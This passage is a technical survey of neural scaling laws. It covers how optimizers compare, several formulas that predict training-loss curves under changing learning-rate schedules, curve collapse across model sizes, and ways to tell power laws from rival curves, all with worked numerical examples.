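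The slopes of two single runs don't show which optimizer scales better either. In the toy model, Adam's loss can fall faster than SGD's early in training and more slowly later, although both have the same exponent across tuned runs. A fair comparison uses the final losses of separately tuned runs, but even these may not determine the exponents. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) used five optimizers to train language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. When they fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to each optimizer separately, the data exponents ranged from 0.24 for Scion, a relative of Muon, to 0.38 for AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay.

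These differences are weak evidence that the optimizers scale differently. Leaving out a single run could change the coefficients and exponents considerably while barely changing the fitted curve, because a larger coefficient compensates for a larger exponent. Volkova and colleagues got more stable fits and better predictions by using the same exponents for all optimizers and giving each optimizer two factors, one multiplying the effective model size and the other the effective amount of data. Lee and colleagues' result would suggest this form for the data term, but Volkova and colleagues assumed equal exponents to stabilize the fit, so the form's success does not prove that the exponents are equal.

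## Formulas for training curves when the learning rate changes

Volkova and colleagues fitted their formula to the final loss of each run. A formula for the whole training curve could also use the thousands of intermediate losses. A power law in the number of steps cannot describe the whole curve, because once the learning rate declines, the loss falls much faster than the earlier part of the curve would suggest. Several newer formulas predict this drop from the learning-rate schedule. They differ mainly in how quickly the loss responds to each reduction in the rate.

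### Why a lower learning rate lowers the loss

Gradient noise makes the weights jitter around the path that noiseless gradient descent would take, and larger steps make the jitter wider. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, calculate what this costs when the loss is a quadratic function of the weights. Late in training, and if the learning rate η changes slowly,

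L(τ) ≈ F(τ) + ¼·η(τ)·V(τ)

F is the loss that noiseless gradient descent would have at the same dynamic time τ, and V is the variance of the batch gradient, summed over all parameters. Halving η halves the second term, but it also halves the speed at which τ grows and F falls. A schedule in which the learning rate starts high and ends low achieves most of the reduction in F and removes most of the noise. Lee and colleagues' softmax network showed a similar trade-off.

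In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in language models. They kept the learning rate at 0.0003 in one run and lowered it to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps in another. They then compared the runs at equal dynamic time. For example, 900 more steps at the high rate and 3,000 at the low rate both add 0.27 to τ. The run with the lower rate had the lower loss, and the gap grew to about 0.09 nats before leveling off. The losses would have been equal if they depended only on dynamic time.

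### A power law in dynamic time

The simplest formula that takes the schedule into account replaces steps with dynamic time:

L = L₀ + A·τ^(−α)

The formula has three fitted constants: the floor L₀, the coefficient A and the exponent α. It works well for constant learning rates. Luo and colleagues fitted it to runs of 14,400 steps at peak rates from 0.0003 to 0.0036, and it explained 99.8% of the variation in the loss.

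It is much less accurate for schedules that decay. Luo and colleagues fitted several formulas to the same three runs of a language model with 25 million parameters. Two of the runs lasted 24,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule. The third lasted 16,000 steps, and its rate dropped suddenly to 30% of the peak halfway through. They then used the formulas to predict the full loss curves of six other runs. Two used warmup–stable–decay schedules, two had sudden drops of other sizes, and the last two were a constant run and a cosine run, each three times as long as its counterpart in the fit.

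The power law in dynamic time had an average error of 1.1%, or 0.038 nats. Good schedules often differ in loss by about 0.02 nats, so the formula is too inaccurate to choose between them, even though these differences are much larger than the variation of about 0.001 nats between random seeds. The formula also wrongly implies that the best schedule stays at the peak learning rate until the end, because it predicts the lowest loss for the run with the most dynamic time.

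The evidence for the one-third exponent includes Liu and colleagues' fit of this formula to the Pythia models, whose learning rate changed during training. Some of the late decline in these models' loss may therefore come from the removal of noise, which would bias the fitted exponent.

### Adding an annealing term

One correction is to subtract a term proportional to the total drop in the learning rate so far, B(η_max − η), from the predicted loss. This amounts to treating the gradient variance V as constant. In Luo and colleagues' test, the correction cut the average error from 1.1% to 0.23%, but it predicts that the loss responds immediately to a drop in the learning rate, while the measured response took many steps.

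Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, add a delay. (Annealing is another word for lowering the learning rate.) Their formula is

L = L₀ + A·τ^(−α) − C·S₂

The annealing area S₂ is a running total that they build up step by step:

m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i), S₂ = Σ m_i

At each step, m gains the latest reduction in the learning rate and loses a small fraction, 1 − λ, of its previous value. A single reduction of size Δη therefore adds Δη·(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ) to S₂ after n steps. With λ = 0.999, 63% of the eventual total is added within 1,000 steps and 95% within 3,000.

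The formula has four fitted constants, plus λ, which the researchers choose from a few candidate values. They fitted it to two runs of 20,000 steps, one constant and one cosine, and predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs on other schedules with an average error of about 0.2%. With a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and λ = 0.999, the fitted formula was

L = 2.628 + 0.429·τ^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

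The next table applies it to three schedules, ignoring warmup. The cosine schedule decays to zero over the whole run. The third schedule stays at the peak rate for 80% of the run and then falls linearly to zero.

| Steps | Schedule | τ | Unfinished progress, 0.429·τ^(−0.550) | Reduction from annealing, 0.411·S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Constant | 4.0 | 0.200 | 0 | 2.828 |
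| 20,000 | Cosine | 2.0 | 0.293 | 0.081 | 2.840 |
| 20,000 | Constant, then linear decay | 3.6 | 0.212 | 0.062 | 2.778 |
| 60,000 | Constant | 12.0 | 0.109 | 0 | 2.737 |
| 60,000 | Cosine | 6.0 | 0.160 | 0.082 | 2.706 |
| 60,000 | Constant, then linear decay | 10.8 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 2.669 |

The cosine schedule covers only half the dynamic time of the constant one. In the short training run, this lost time raises the loss more than annealing lowers it, so the constant rate ends with a slightly lower loss. In the long training run, the progress term is flatter, so the lost time matters less and the cosine schedule ends with the lower loss. With these constants, the two schedules give equal final losses at about 25,000 steps. The third schedule is better than both because it loses only a tenth of the dynamic time and still gets most of the benefit of annealing.

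Tissue and colleagues recommend annealing the learning rate over the last 10% to 20% of a run. In the 60,000-step example, annealing over the last 10%, 20% and 30% gives losses of 2.672, 2.669 and 2.670, so the exact length hardly matters.

The fitted floor of 2.628 is higher than the irreducible loss. Lowering the learning rate slowly from 0.0002 to zero eventually reduces the loss by 0.082, so a very long run with full annealing would approach 2.546. A floor fitted to constant-rate runs also includes the noise at that rate, so it is too large to subtract when measuring a scaling exponent for annealed runs.

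The annealing term has a more serious flaw. It counts the steps since each reduction even when the learning rate is zero. Suppose a run of 20,000 steps stays at the peak rate for 17,000 steps and then at zero for 3,000. The formula gives a final loss of 2.769, lower than that of any 20,000-step run in the table. But a network with a learning rate of zero does not change, so its loss would stay at about 2.847, its value at step 17,000.

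Luo and colleagues prove that minimizing the formula over all schedules that never raise the learning rate always gives a schedule that stays at the peak rate up to some step and then falls to zero within two steps. The formula is therefore useful for comparing schedules of ordinary shape but not for finding the best one.

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds the annealing term, with λ = 0.996, to a scaling law for models trained on text and captioned images. In that paper, the benefit of annealing grows with model size for the loss on text but barely depends on size for the loss on captions. The coefficient C is therefore not universal, and a value fitted to one model size or type of data may not apply to another.

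### A response to each reduction

Luo and colleagues replace the annealing term with a sum over all reductions in the learning rate. They derive it by imagining a series of runs between a constant schedule and the real one. Run k follows the real schedule for k steps and then keeps its learning rate constant. Neighboring runs differ by a single reduction, so comparing them at equal dynamic time shows how much that reduction lowered the loss. These differences add up to the total gap in loss between the constant run and the real one.

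The reductions in a smooth schedule are too small to measure one at a time. The researchers therefore studied large, sudden drops, first one per run and then eight in a row. The response to each drop followed the same pattern:

- Its final size was roughly proportional to the drop in the learning rate.
- It approached that size as a power law, not exponentially.
- Its speed depended on the learning rate after the drop, but hardly on what had happened before.

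The resulting multi-power law is

L(t) = L₀ + A·τ^(−α) − B·Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k)·G_k

G_k = 1 − (1 + C·η_k^(−γ)·τ_k)^(−β)

The sum runs over all steps k up to the current step t, and τ_k is the dynamic time since step k. The response G_k starts near 0 and approaches 1. The seven fitted constants are L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ. Because the response depends on dynamic time instead of steps, it stops changing when the learning rate reaches zero.

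With β = 0.4, for example, half of the response has arrived when C·η_k^(−γ)·τ_k reaches about 4.7, but 90% has arrived only when it reaches about 315, which takes 67 times as long. For an exponential response, 90% takes only 3.3 times as long as half. Because of this slow tail, a learning rate reduction very close to the end of training has no time to take full effect, which matters when choosing a schedule.

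In Luo and colleagues' test on the 25-million-parameter model, the formulas compared as follows:

| Formula | Fitted constants | Average error | Worst error | Schedule with the lowest predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in dynamic time | 3 | 1.11% | 2.41% | Peak rate throughout |
| With a term for the total drop | 4 | 0.23% | 1.08% | Peak rate, then zero at the last step |
| Tissue and colleagues' formula | 4, plus λ | 0.14% | 0.47% | Peak rate, then zero within two steps |
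| Multi-power law | 7 | 0.12% | 0.40% | Peak rate, then a gradual decay |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from including the drop in any form. The multi-power law's lead over Tissue and colleagues' formula is small here and somewhat larger in bigger models, where the average errors were 0.13% against 0.22% with 100 million parameters and 0.19% against 0.25% with 400 million. The two formulas differ more in the shape of the curve than in average error. During a linear decay, the multi-power law bends the same way as the measured loss, while Tissue and colleagues' formula bends the opposite way.

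The formula also worked for schedules unlike those used to derive it, including one that repeatedly rose and fell and one that moved between randomly chosen rates. For a 400-million-parameter model, the researchers fitted it to two 24,000-step runs and predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step cosine run to within 0.007 nats. A plain power law in the number of steps, fitted to the final losses of six cosine runs, had an error of 0.024 nats and took 4.8 times as much compute.

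Minimizing the predicted final loss over all decreasing schedules gave a schedule like warmup–stable–decay, although the fit contained no such run. It stays at the peak rate for most of training and then falls to less than a twentieth of the peak. In the 400-million-parameter model, the decay takes roughly the last quarter of a 24,000-step run. If x is the fraction of the decay phase completed, the rate follows approximately

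η = η_max·(1 − x)^1.5

In real training, the optimized schedules beat cosine by more than 0.02 nats at several model sizes. They also beat warmup–stable–decay schedules with linear or exponential decay, even after the researchers tuned the decay length. Those schedules still did worse when their final learning rate was lowered to nearly zero, so the shape of the decay mattered too.

The constants hold only for one model, batch size and peak learning rate. After refitting, the formula worked for batches half and twice the size, but its accuracy declined slightly when the peak rate rose from 0.0003 to 0.0006. Small errors also appeared at the end of long runs. The formula can't be used to find the best peak rate, because Luo and colleagues assume the developer has already chosen it.

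### A theory of progress and forgetting

Luo and colleagues found their formula by experiment. A very similar one follows from the linear models with power-law features. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derive it for one-pass training with any learning-rate schedule. They start from the same features as the earlier calculations for a constant rate, with variances λ_k ∝ k^(−b) and weight gaps v_k. (These λ_k have nothing to do with the constant λ in the annealing term.)

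In dynamic time, the learning rate affects only the noise, through the ratio γ = η/B, where B is now the batch size. A higher rate enlarges each random push, and a bigger batch averages more of it away. The expected squared gap is therefore

E[v_k²(τ)] = v_k²(0)·e^(−2λ_kτ) + ∫ e^(−2λ_k(τ−z))·γ(z)·q_k(z) dz

where the integral runs over all earlier dynamic times z, from 0 to τ. The first term is the original error that training has not yet corrected. In the second, q_k(z) is the variance of the gradient from one example, and the exponential is the fraction of the noise from time z that still remains.

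The gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so q_k is roughly λ_k times the sum of the reducible loss and the label noise σ². Multiplying the equation by λ_k and summing over all features gives the reducible loss:

R(τ) ≈ N^(−(a−1)) + e(τ) + ∫ K(τ−z)·[R(z) + σ²]·γ(z) dz

The first two terms are the familiar ones for limited model size and unfinished learning, and e(τ) falls as τ^(−(a−1)/b). The function K, which Li and colleagues call the forgetting kernel, is

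K(u) = Σ λ_k² e^(−2λ_k u)

It measures how much noise is left after a dynamic time u. Training quickly removes noise in the strong features and slowly removes it in the weak ones. By time u, it has cleared the features up to rank u^(1/b), and adding up k^(−2b) beyond that rank gives

K(u) ∝ u^(−(2−1/b))

The loss R still appears on both sides, as in Paquette and colleagues' equation for a constant rate. Li and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, this feedback changes the result by at most a constant factor. They can then replace R(z) inside the integral with e(z), which gives the functional scaling law:

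R(τ) ≈ N^(−(a−1)) + e(τ) + ∫ K(τ−z)·[e(z) + σ²]·γ(z) dz

The law has this name because the loss depends on a whole function, the schedule γ, instead of a few numbers. In this form, the law holds throughout training for hard tasks, where a is at most b. For easier tasks, it holds up to a dynamic time of about N^b, and Li and colleagues prove modified versions for later times. All terms are accurate only up to constant factors.

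With a constant learning rate and noisy labels, the integral settles at a level proportional to γσ². A constant schedule therefore has a noise floor, and the only way to lower it is to train at a lower rate, which slows progress. For a fixed amount of data D, the best compromise has γ proportional to D^(−s/(1+s)), where s = (a−1)/b is the time exponent. The loss then falls with the same power of D. Decaying schedules can make fast progress first and remove the noise afterwards, so they get a larger optimal data exponent:

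| Schedule, with the best peak rate | Hard task (a below b) | Value for a = 1.5, b = 2 | Easier task (a above b) | Value for a = 1.5, b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (a−1)/(a−1+b) | 0.20 | (a−1)/(a−1+b) | 0.29 |
| Exponential decay | (a−1)/b, with a logarithmic penalty | 0.25 | (a−1)/a, with a logarithmic penalty | 0.33 |
| Constant, then exponential decay | (a−1)/b | 0.25 | (a−1)/a, with a smaller logarithmic penalty | 0.33 |

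Exponential decay has the penalty because it spends much of the run at low learning rates. If the rate falls to 1/K of its peak after K steps, the total dynamic time is smaller than that of a constant schedule by a factor of about log K. Holding the rate at its peak before decaying it makes up for this reduction. On hard tasks, the decay phase can take up a smaller share of the run as runs get longer, because most of the remaining loss comes from unlearned features rather than noise.

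The noise term also determines the best shape of the decay. Let r be the dynamic time remaining until the end, and keep the batch size fixed. When label noise dominates, the noise term is proportional to the sum of K(r)·η² over all steps. For a given number of steps and a given total dynamic time, this sum is smallest when K(r)·η² is the same at every step. The learning rate must then fall as r^(1−1/(2b)), and solving for r gives

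η ∝ (remaining steps)^(2b−1)

*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the best schedule changes abruptly where a equals b, from a power-law decay for easier tasks to warmup–stable–decay for harder ones. The exponent of the power-law decay is 2b − 1. With b = 1.25 it is 1.5, the same as in the schedule that Luo and colleagues found numerically, but the match is only suggestive without a measurement of b for their language models.

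### From kernel regression to language models

Rewriting the noise integral in terms of changes in the learning rate turns the functional scaling law into nearly the same form as the multi-power law. Each reduction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to its size, multiplied by

1 − (1 + c·u)^(−(1−1/b))

where u is the dynamic time since the reduction and c is a constant. This explains why the measured response had a power-law tail: the features together forget noise as a power law, just as they learn as one.

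Luo and colleagues derived a similar result for a quadratic loss with power laws in its curvature and gradient noise. Neither derivation explains the factor η_k^(−γ) in the multi-power law, which makes the speed of the response depend on the current learning rate. Luo and colleagues suspect that lowering the rate also changes the curvature around the weights, which cannot happen with a quadratic loss. Leaving the factor out raised the average error only from 0.12% to 0.14%.

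In simulations of kernel regression, the functional scaling law closely followed the loss under cosine, warmup–stable–decay and cyclic schedules. For language models, Li and colleagues use a version with seven fitted constants. The main difference from the multi-power law is that learning-rate reductions early in training have a larger effect, because the loss and therefore the gradient noise are larger then.

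They fitted this version to a single run per model, for Llama models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. In these runs, the learning rate dropped to 32% of its peak after 80% of training and to 10% after 90%. The predicted curves for cosine and warmup–stable–decay schedules closely matched the measured ones.

The researchers also used the formula to find the best schedule for a 1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This schedule again kept the learning rate at its peak for a long time, then lowered it to far below 10% of the peak. In real training, it gave a lower loss than the three standard schedules.

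These tests support the form of the law but provide little evidence about where it comes from. Li and colleagues fitted the exponents to the loss curves instead of calculating them from the data's features. A softmax network whose weights first grow and then settle could also produce a progress term and a noise term, so a good fit does not show that a language model learns like a linear model.

### Changing batch size and learning rate together

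The multi-power law and Tissue and colleagues' formula have no variable for batch size. In the functional scaling law, batch size matters only through γ = η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so two runs with the same dynamic time can end with different losses if their schedules for γ differ.

If b = 2, then K(u) = (1 + u)^(−1.5). In a run with a total dynamic time of 99 and a constant ratio γ, label noise alone gives a final noise term of 1.8γσ², up to a constant factor. The last 24 units of dynamic time contribute 1.6γσ² of this, and the first 75 contribute only 0.2γσ².

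If the ratio is reduced to a quarter of its value for the last 24 units of dynamic time, the noise term falls to 0.6γσ², a third of its original size. If the reduction comes in the first 24 units instead, the noise term falls only to about 1.78γσ², because the noise from that period would have decayed by the end of training anyway. Both runs cover the same dynamic time and have the same progress term. They also use the same amount of data, since each unit of dynamic time takes 1/γ examples.

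Cutting the learning rate or enlarging the batch lowers the ratio of learning rate to batch size. With a quarter of the learning rate, training takes four times as many steps to cover the same dynamic time. With a batch four times as large, it processes the same examples as that longer run in the original number of steps. According to the theory, both methods give the same loss from the same data. Enlarging the batch late in training could therefore replace some learning-rate decay and shorten the run if enough processors are available.

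This equivalence applies to plain stochastic gradient descent with small steps. Adam rescales its gradients, and in Lee and colleagues' network its best learning rate grew roughly as the square root of the batch size rather than linearly. So η/B is probably the wrong variable for Adam, and a schedule that changes both the learning rate and the batch size needs to be tested separately.

### Curve collapse

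All the formulas so far need fitted constants for each model. Qiu and colleagues instead compare whole loss curves from models of different sizes, and do not need a formula for their shape. Let T be the number of tokens for which a model trains, and x the fraction of training completed. They subtract the irreducible loss L₀ and divide by the reducible loss at the end:

ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − L₀) / (L(T) − L₀)

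Every normalized curve therefore ends at 1, so a collapse is informative only before the end.

The researchers tested this on transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on chess games or tokenized images, and on simpler networks trained on an artificial regression task. They first estimated how many tokens each model size should get for the lowest loss at a given compute budget. When they trained each model on that many tokens, the normalized curves nearly coincided.

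For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from the additive formula. Write the reducible loss as T^(−μ) + N^(−ν), leaving out coefficients. At the best split of compute, μ·T^(−μ) = ν·N^(−ν), so the first term is always r = ν/μ times the second. The normalized curve is then

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

Model size no longer appears in the formula. If both exponents are 1/3, for example, r is 1, and after one-eighth of training every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss. If the data grows too quickly with model size, unfinished training accounts for a smaller share of the loss in larger models, and the curves separate. In the chess experiment, the best amount of data grew as N^1.02. Using N^1.2 instead made the final losses only slightly worse but visibly separated the curves.

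The collapse also requires subtracting a value close to the irreducible loss L₀, so a good collapse is some evidence that the estimate of L₀ is accurate.

With a decaying learning rate, the curves no longer follow the additive formula, but they still collapse. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues return to their noise formula. They predict the loss under a new schedule from the loss under a constant one at the same dynamic time:

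L_new(τ) ≈ L_const(τ) + α·(η_new − η_const)·V_new(τ)

V_new is the gradient variance measured during the new run, with a correction for Adam's rescaling. The only fitted constant is α, and a single value of 0.21 gave good predictions for the image-token models across several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. This value is close to the 1/4 from the quadratic calculation.

The ratio of gradient variance to reducible loss depended on the schedule and on x, but hardly on model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the reducible loss by nearly the same factor in every model, and normalization still removes the differences due to model size.

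The noise formula resembles the simple correction for the total drop in the learning rate, which Luo and colleagues found inaccurate. Qiu and colleagues attribute their better result to measuring V instead of treating it as constant. But V must be measured in the same run whose loss is being predicted, so the formula is more useful for explaining a schedule's effect than for forecasting it.

Learning-rate decay tightens the collapse. For up to the last half of training, the normalized curves of different models differed by less than the loss curves of a single model trained with different random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. Dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels most of the random fluctuations accumulated up to a given point, because the final loss shares them. Only the noise added after that point remains, and there is little of it when the learning rate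 is low. The measured spread matched the prediction, which is proportional to the square root of the current learning rate times the remaining share of dynamic time.

Collapse lets a developer predict a run's final loss from its early loss. If ℓ is 1.5 at some point in the training of small models, and a large model has a reducible loss of 0.6 at the same point, its final reducible loss should be 0.4. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Celerity family of language models. They found that the curves collapse when the optimizer settings are right for each model's data budget, even if width, depth, batch size and weight decay all change with model size. They used departures from the common curve as an early warning of training problems, and predicted final losses to stop unpromising tuning runs early.

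### Choosing a formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' additive formula is enough to predict final losses when runs use the same schedule shape stretched to different lengths, because every run then ends with a similar degree of annealing. But fitting it requires many complete runs and cannot use their intermediate losses.

A power law in dynamic time suits training at a constant learning rate. It is the natural choice for testing theories of the dynamic exponent, provided that the fit excludes any part of the curve where the learning rate falls. Model selection is still needed to determine whether a power law is the right curve for constant-rate training.

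Tissue and colleagues' formula is a good first choice for comparing a few ordinary schedules, since it has few constants and its error is only slightly larger than the multi-power law's. The multi-power law is safer for designing a new schedule because it does not predict a benefit from suddenly dropping the learning rate to zero. The language-model version of the functional scaling law can also be used for this, although its published tests cover fewer runs. If the batch size changes during training, the functional scaling law's original form, which includes η/B, gives the clearest prediction, at least for plain stochastic gradient descent.

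Collapse is most useful to developers who train a family of models with one recipe. They can use it to detect that a large run has gone wrong, even without a formula for the loss, but not to determine which schedule the family should have used.

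## Telling a power law from other curves

Unlike curve collapse, measuring an exponent requires a formula, and two formulas fitted to the same losses can give exponents that differ by a factor of two. Much of this difference comes from the irreducible loss, because a small error in it changes the exponent considerably. Several other kinds of curve also resemble a power law over the range that most experiments cover.

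### The slope when the floor is missing

Write the loss as L = E + R, where E is the irreducible loss and the reducible loss R falls as x^(−α). Here x can be data, steps or model size. Someone who plots L without subtracting E sees a slope of

−d log L / d log x = αR/(E + R)

The apparent exponent is the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With a true exponent α = 1/3, an irreducible loss E = 1.7 and a reducible loss R = 0.7, the apparent exponent is about 0.10. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no irreducible loss, reported 0.095 for data.

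The apparent exponent shrinks as training improves, so the plotted line bends, but the bend is easy to miss. Over an eightfold range of data centered on R = 0.7, the curve in this example departs from a straight line by at most about 0.03 nats. Over a 64-fold range, the gap grows to 0.12 nats.

A missing floor probably doesn't fully explain the exponent of 0.095. Kaplan and colleagues used datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and their formula gives a loss of about 4.0 nats for the smallest and 2.1 for the largest. If the true curve had a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 1/3, its slope on a log-log plot would have dropped from 0.19 to 0.06 over that range, and a straight line would have fit it badly. The estimate of 1.7 also came from different text and a different tokenizer.

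In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) added a floor to the fit for the six Pythia models, which Michaud and colleagues had fitted without one. This nearly doubled the exponent for model size and cut the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. In the quantization model, the higher exponent would raise the estimate of b from 1.08 to about 1.16.

Subtracting a slightly wrong floor also distorts the exponent. If the assumed floor is E′, the apparent exponent is αR/(R + E − E′). The table shows the apparent exponent when the true exponent is 0.33.

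| Reducible loss R | Floor 0.1 too low | Floor 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The error is largest for the best-trained models, which matter most for extrapolation. So Barkeshli and colleagues advise fitting the floor E together with the exponent instead of drawing a line through L − E.

### How the data exponent rose from 0.095 to 0.37

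In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor and a term for model size to the fitted curve, and at the same time matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Their data exponent was 0.28, with a floor of 1.69 nats.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the losses from a plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and refitted the same formula. The exponent rose to 0.37 and the floor to 1.82, because the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The originally published uncertainties were also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

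The two sets of constants give similar predictions over much of the measured range. For a model of unlimited size trained on 100 billion tokens, they predict losses of 2.03 and 2.01, although their floors differ by 0.13. The set with the higher floor also has the larger exponent, which nearly offsets the difference.

The correction removes support that Bordelon and colleagues cited for their linear model, namely that the best amount of data grows somewhat faster with compute than the best model size. The additive formula implies this with the original exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. With the corrected exponents, the best model size grows slightly faster, as C^0.51 against C^0.49 for data.

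### One formula for all model sizes

Barkeshli and colleagues also question the additive formula itself. They fitted the formula, a small neural network and a kernel regression to 80% of a set of 240 recovered losses, predicted the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The neural network and the kernel regression, which don't assume a power law, had about half the squared error of the additive formula on the held-out runs. The researchers recommend using such a regression to find the best model size for each compute budget.

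Their test holds out runs at random, so most of the predicted points lie between fitted ones. Developers usually need to predict results for a run larger than any they have done, and there is no particular reason to expect a flexible regression to be accurate there. The result shows that the additive formula misses some structure in the data, but it doesn't show that a neural network would extrapolate better.

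The researchers then fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size. This cut the squared error to about a sixth, partly because the separate curves have many more constants to fit. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41. Some of this spread may be real, but each curve also has its own fitted floor, and the earlier table shows that errors of 0.1 in the floor can produce a similar spread.

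The fitted exponent also depends on how model size is defined. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text with a context of only 100 tokens. When they counted all parameters, the best model size and the best amount of data grew almost in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. When they left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into vectors, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues' C^0.73. Changing the parameter count therefore reproduced most of the disagreement between the two earlier results, without any change to the learning-rate schedule.

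| Fit | Runs | Treatment of the floor | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Their own | None | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Their own | One floor, 1.69 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues' | One floor, 1.82 | 0.37 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues' | One for each model size | 0.41 on average |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | Two-layer transformers | One for each model size | 0.51 on average |

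### Rival curves

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the simple power law. They differ in how many constants they have and in how they bend on logarithmic axes.

| Curve | Formula | Constants | Shape on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | A·x^(−α) | 2 | Straight |
| Power law with a floor | E + A·x^(−α) | 3 | Flattens |
| Exponential with a floor | E + A·e^(−cx) | 3 | Steepens, then flattens quickly |
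| Two-term power law | E + A·x^(−α) + B·x^(−β) | 5 | Flattens, even after subtracting E |
| Smoothly broken power law | A·x^(−α₁)·(1 + (x/x_c)^(1/w))^(−w(α₂−α₁)) | 5 | Changes slope from α₁ to α₂ around x_c |

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general version of the last formula. The constant w sets how gradually the slope changes. Unlike a floor or a second power-law term, a break can make the curve steeper.

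A single exponential is easy to rule out. It has as many constants as a power law with a floor, so comparing their errors is fair. For Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer language models, the exponential's squared error was 53 times larger than the power law's for curves of loss against data and 11 times larger for curves of loss against model size.

A sum of several exponentials is much harder to distinguish from a power law. One example has five exponentials with rates of 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, each weighted in proportion to the cube root of its rate, plus a suitable constant. This sum stays within 2.5% of t^(−1/3) from t = 1 to t = 1,000, so roughly one exponential for each factor of ten in time is enough. By t = 100,000, the exponentials have died away, leaving only the constant, which is 60% above the power law. A linear model with finitely many features has exactly this kind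 of loss curve, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether slower features remain to be learned.

### Choosing between formulas

A formula with more constants nearly always fits better, so a fair comparison has to penalize them. A common method for small samples is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = n·ln(S/n) + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of measurements, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted constants. The best formula is the one with the lowest value. With seven measurements, a third constant is worth adding only if it reduces S by a factor of at least 2.7. A fourth has to reduce S by a further factor of 7.4, and a fifth by another factor of about 400.

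In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) used this criterion on networks that predict how metals respond to light. They calculated the optical properties of 201,361 metallic compounds and trained networks with about 10 million parameters on seven subsets of 2,500 to 160,000 compounds. They compared a power law, a power law with a floor and two smoothly broken power laws.

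A broken power law best fit how loss changed with dataset size in all three network designs. The exponent was 0.15 to 0.18 for small datasets and 0.38 to 0.42 for large ones, with the change at 27,000 to 52,000 compounds. Extrapolating from the small datasets would predict that eight times more data lowers the loss by about 28%, while the exponent for large datasets gives about 56%. For model size, a power law with a floor fit best.

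The evidence for the steeper slope comes from only two or three dataset sizes, though the slope appeared in every design. It also depends on network size. With about 1 million parameters, the loss followed a single power law, and with the fewest parameters it flattened beyond 40,000 compounds. Großmann and colleagues suggest that large networks can fit a small dataset in many ways and learn finer detail only once the data rule most of these out. The break may therefore come from using one network size for every dataset, and it need not appear in a curve of the lowest loss that any network size reaches on each dataset.

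AICc compares curves only on existing measurements. To test an extrapolation, researchers leave the largest runs out of the fit and then predict them, as Luo and colleagues did with their 128,000-step run. This test quickly shows when a fitted curve omits the irreducible loss. In the earlier example, a straight line on log-log axes through the losses at the two ends of the 64-fold range, 3.10 and 2.05, predicts a loss of 1.67 for eight times more data. The true value is 1.88, and the prediction is below even the irreducible loss of 1.7.

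Sharing constants between fits also limits their freedom. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters using several optimizers. They fitted loss against compute with the two-term formula and gave all optimizers the same floor, which makes sense because the irreducible loss is a property of the text. If each optimizer had its own floor, a small difference between the measured losses could become a large predicted difference at untested scales.

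The new optimizer ADANA averages gradients over a period that grows with training time. AdamW needed up to 40% more compute to reach the same loss. ADANA's advantage over AdamW grew with scale, while Muon's shrank. Such comparisons require very accurate loss curves. If the compute exponent is 1/6, then 40% more compute lowers the reducible loss by only 5.5%, or 0.04 nats when the reducible loss is 0.7 nats.

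If two optimizers follow single power laws with the same exponent and floor, the ratio of the compute they need to reach a given loss is the same at every scale. A changing ratio suggests that their exponents differ. But if the loss follows a two-term formula, the ratio can also change because the optimizers differ in how much of their loss comes from each term. Ferbach and colleagues' fits therefore don't settle whether an optimizer can change the final exponent.

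### The same curve from different causes

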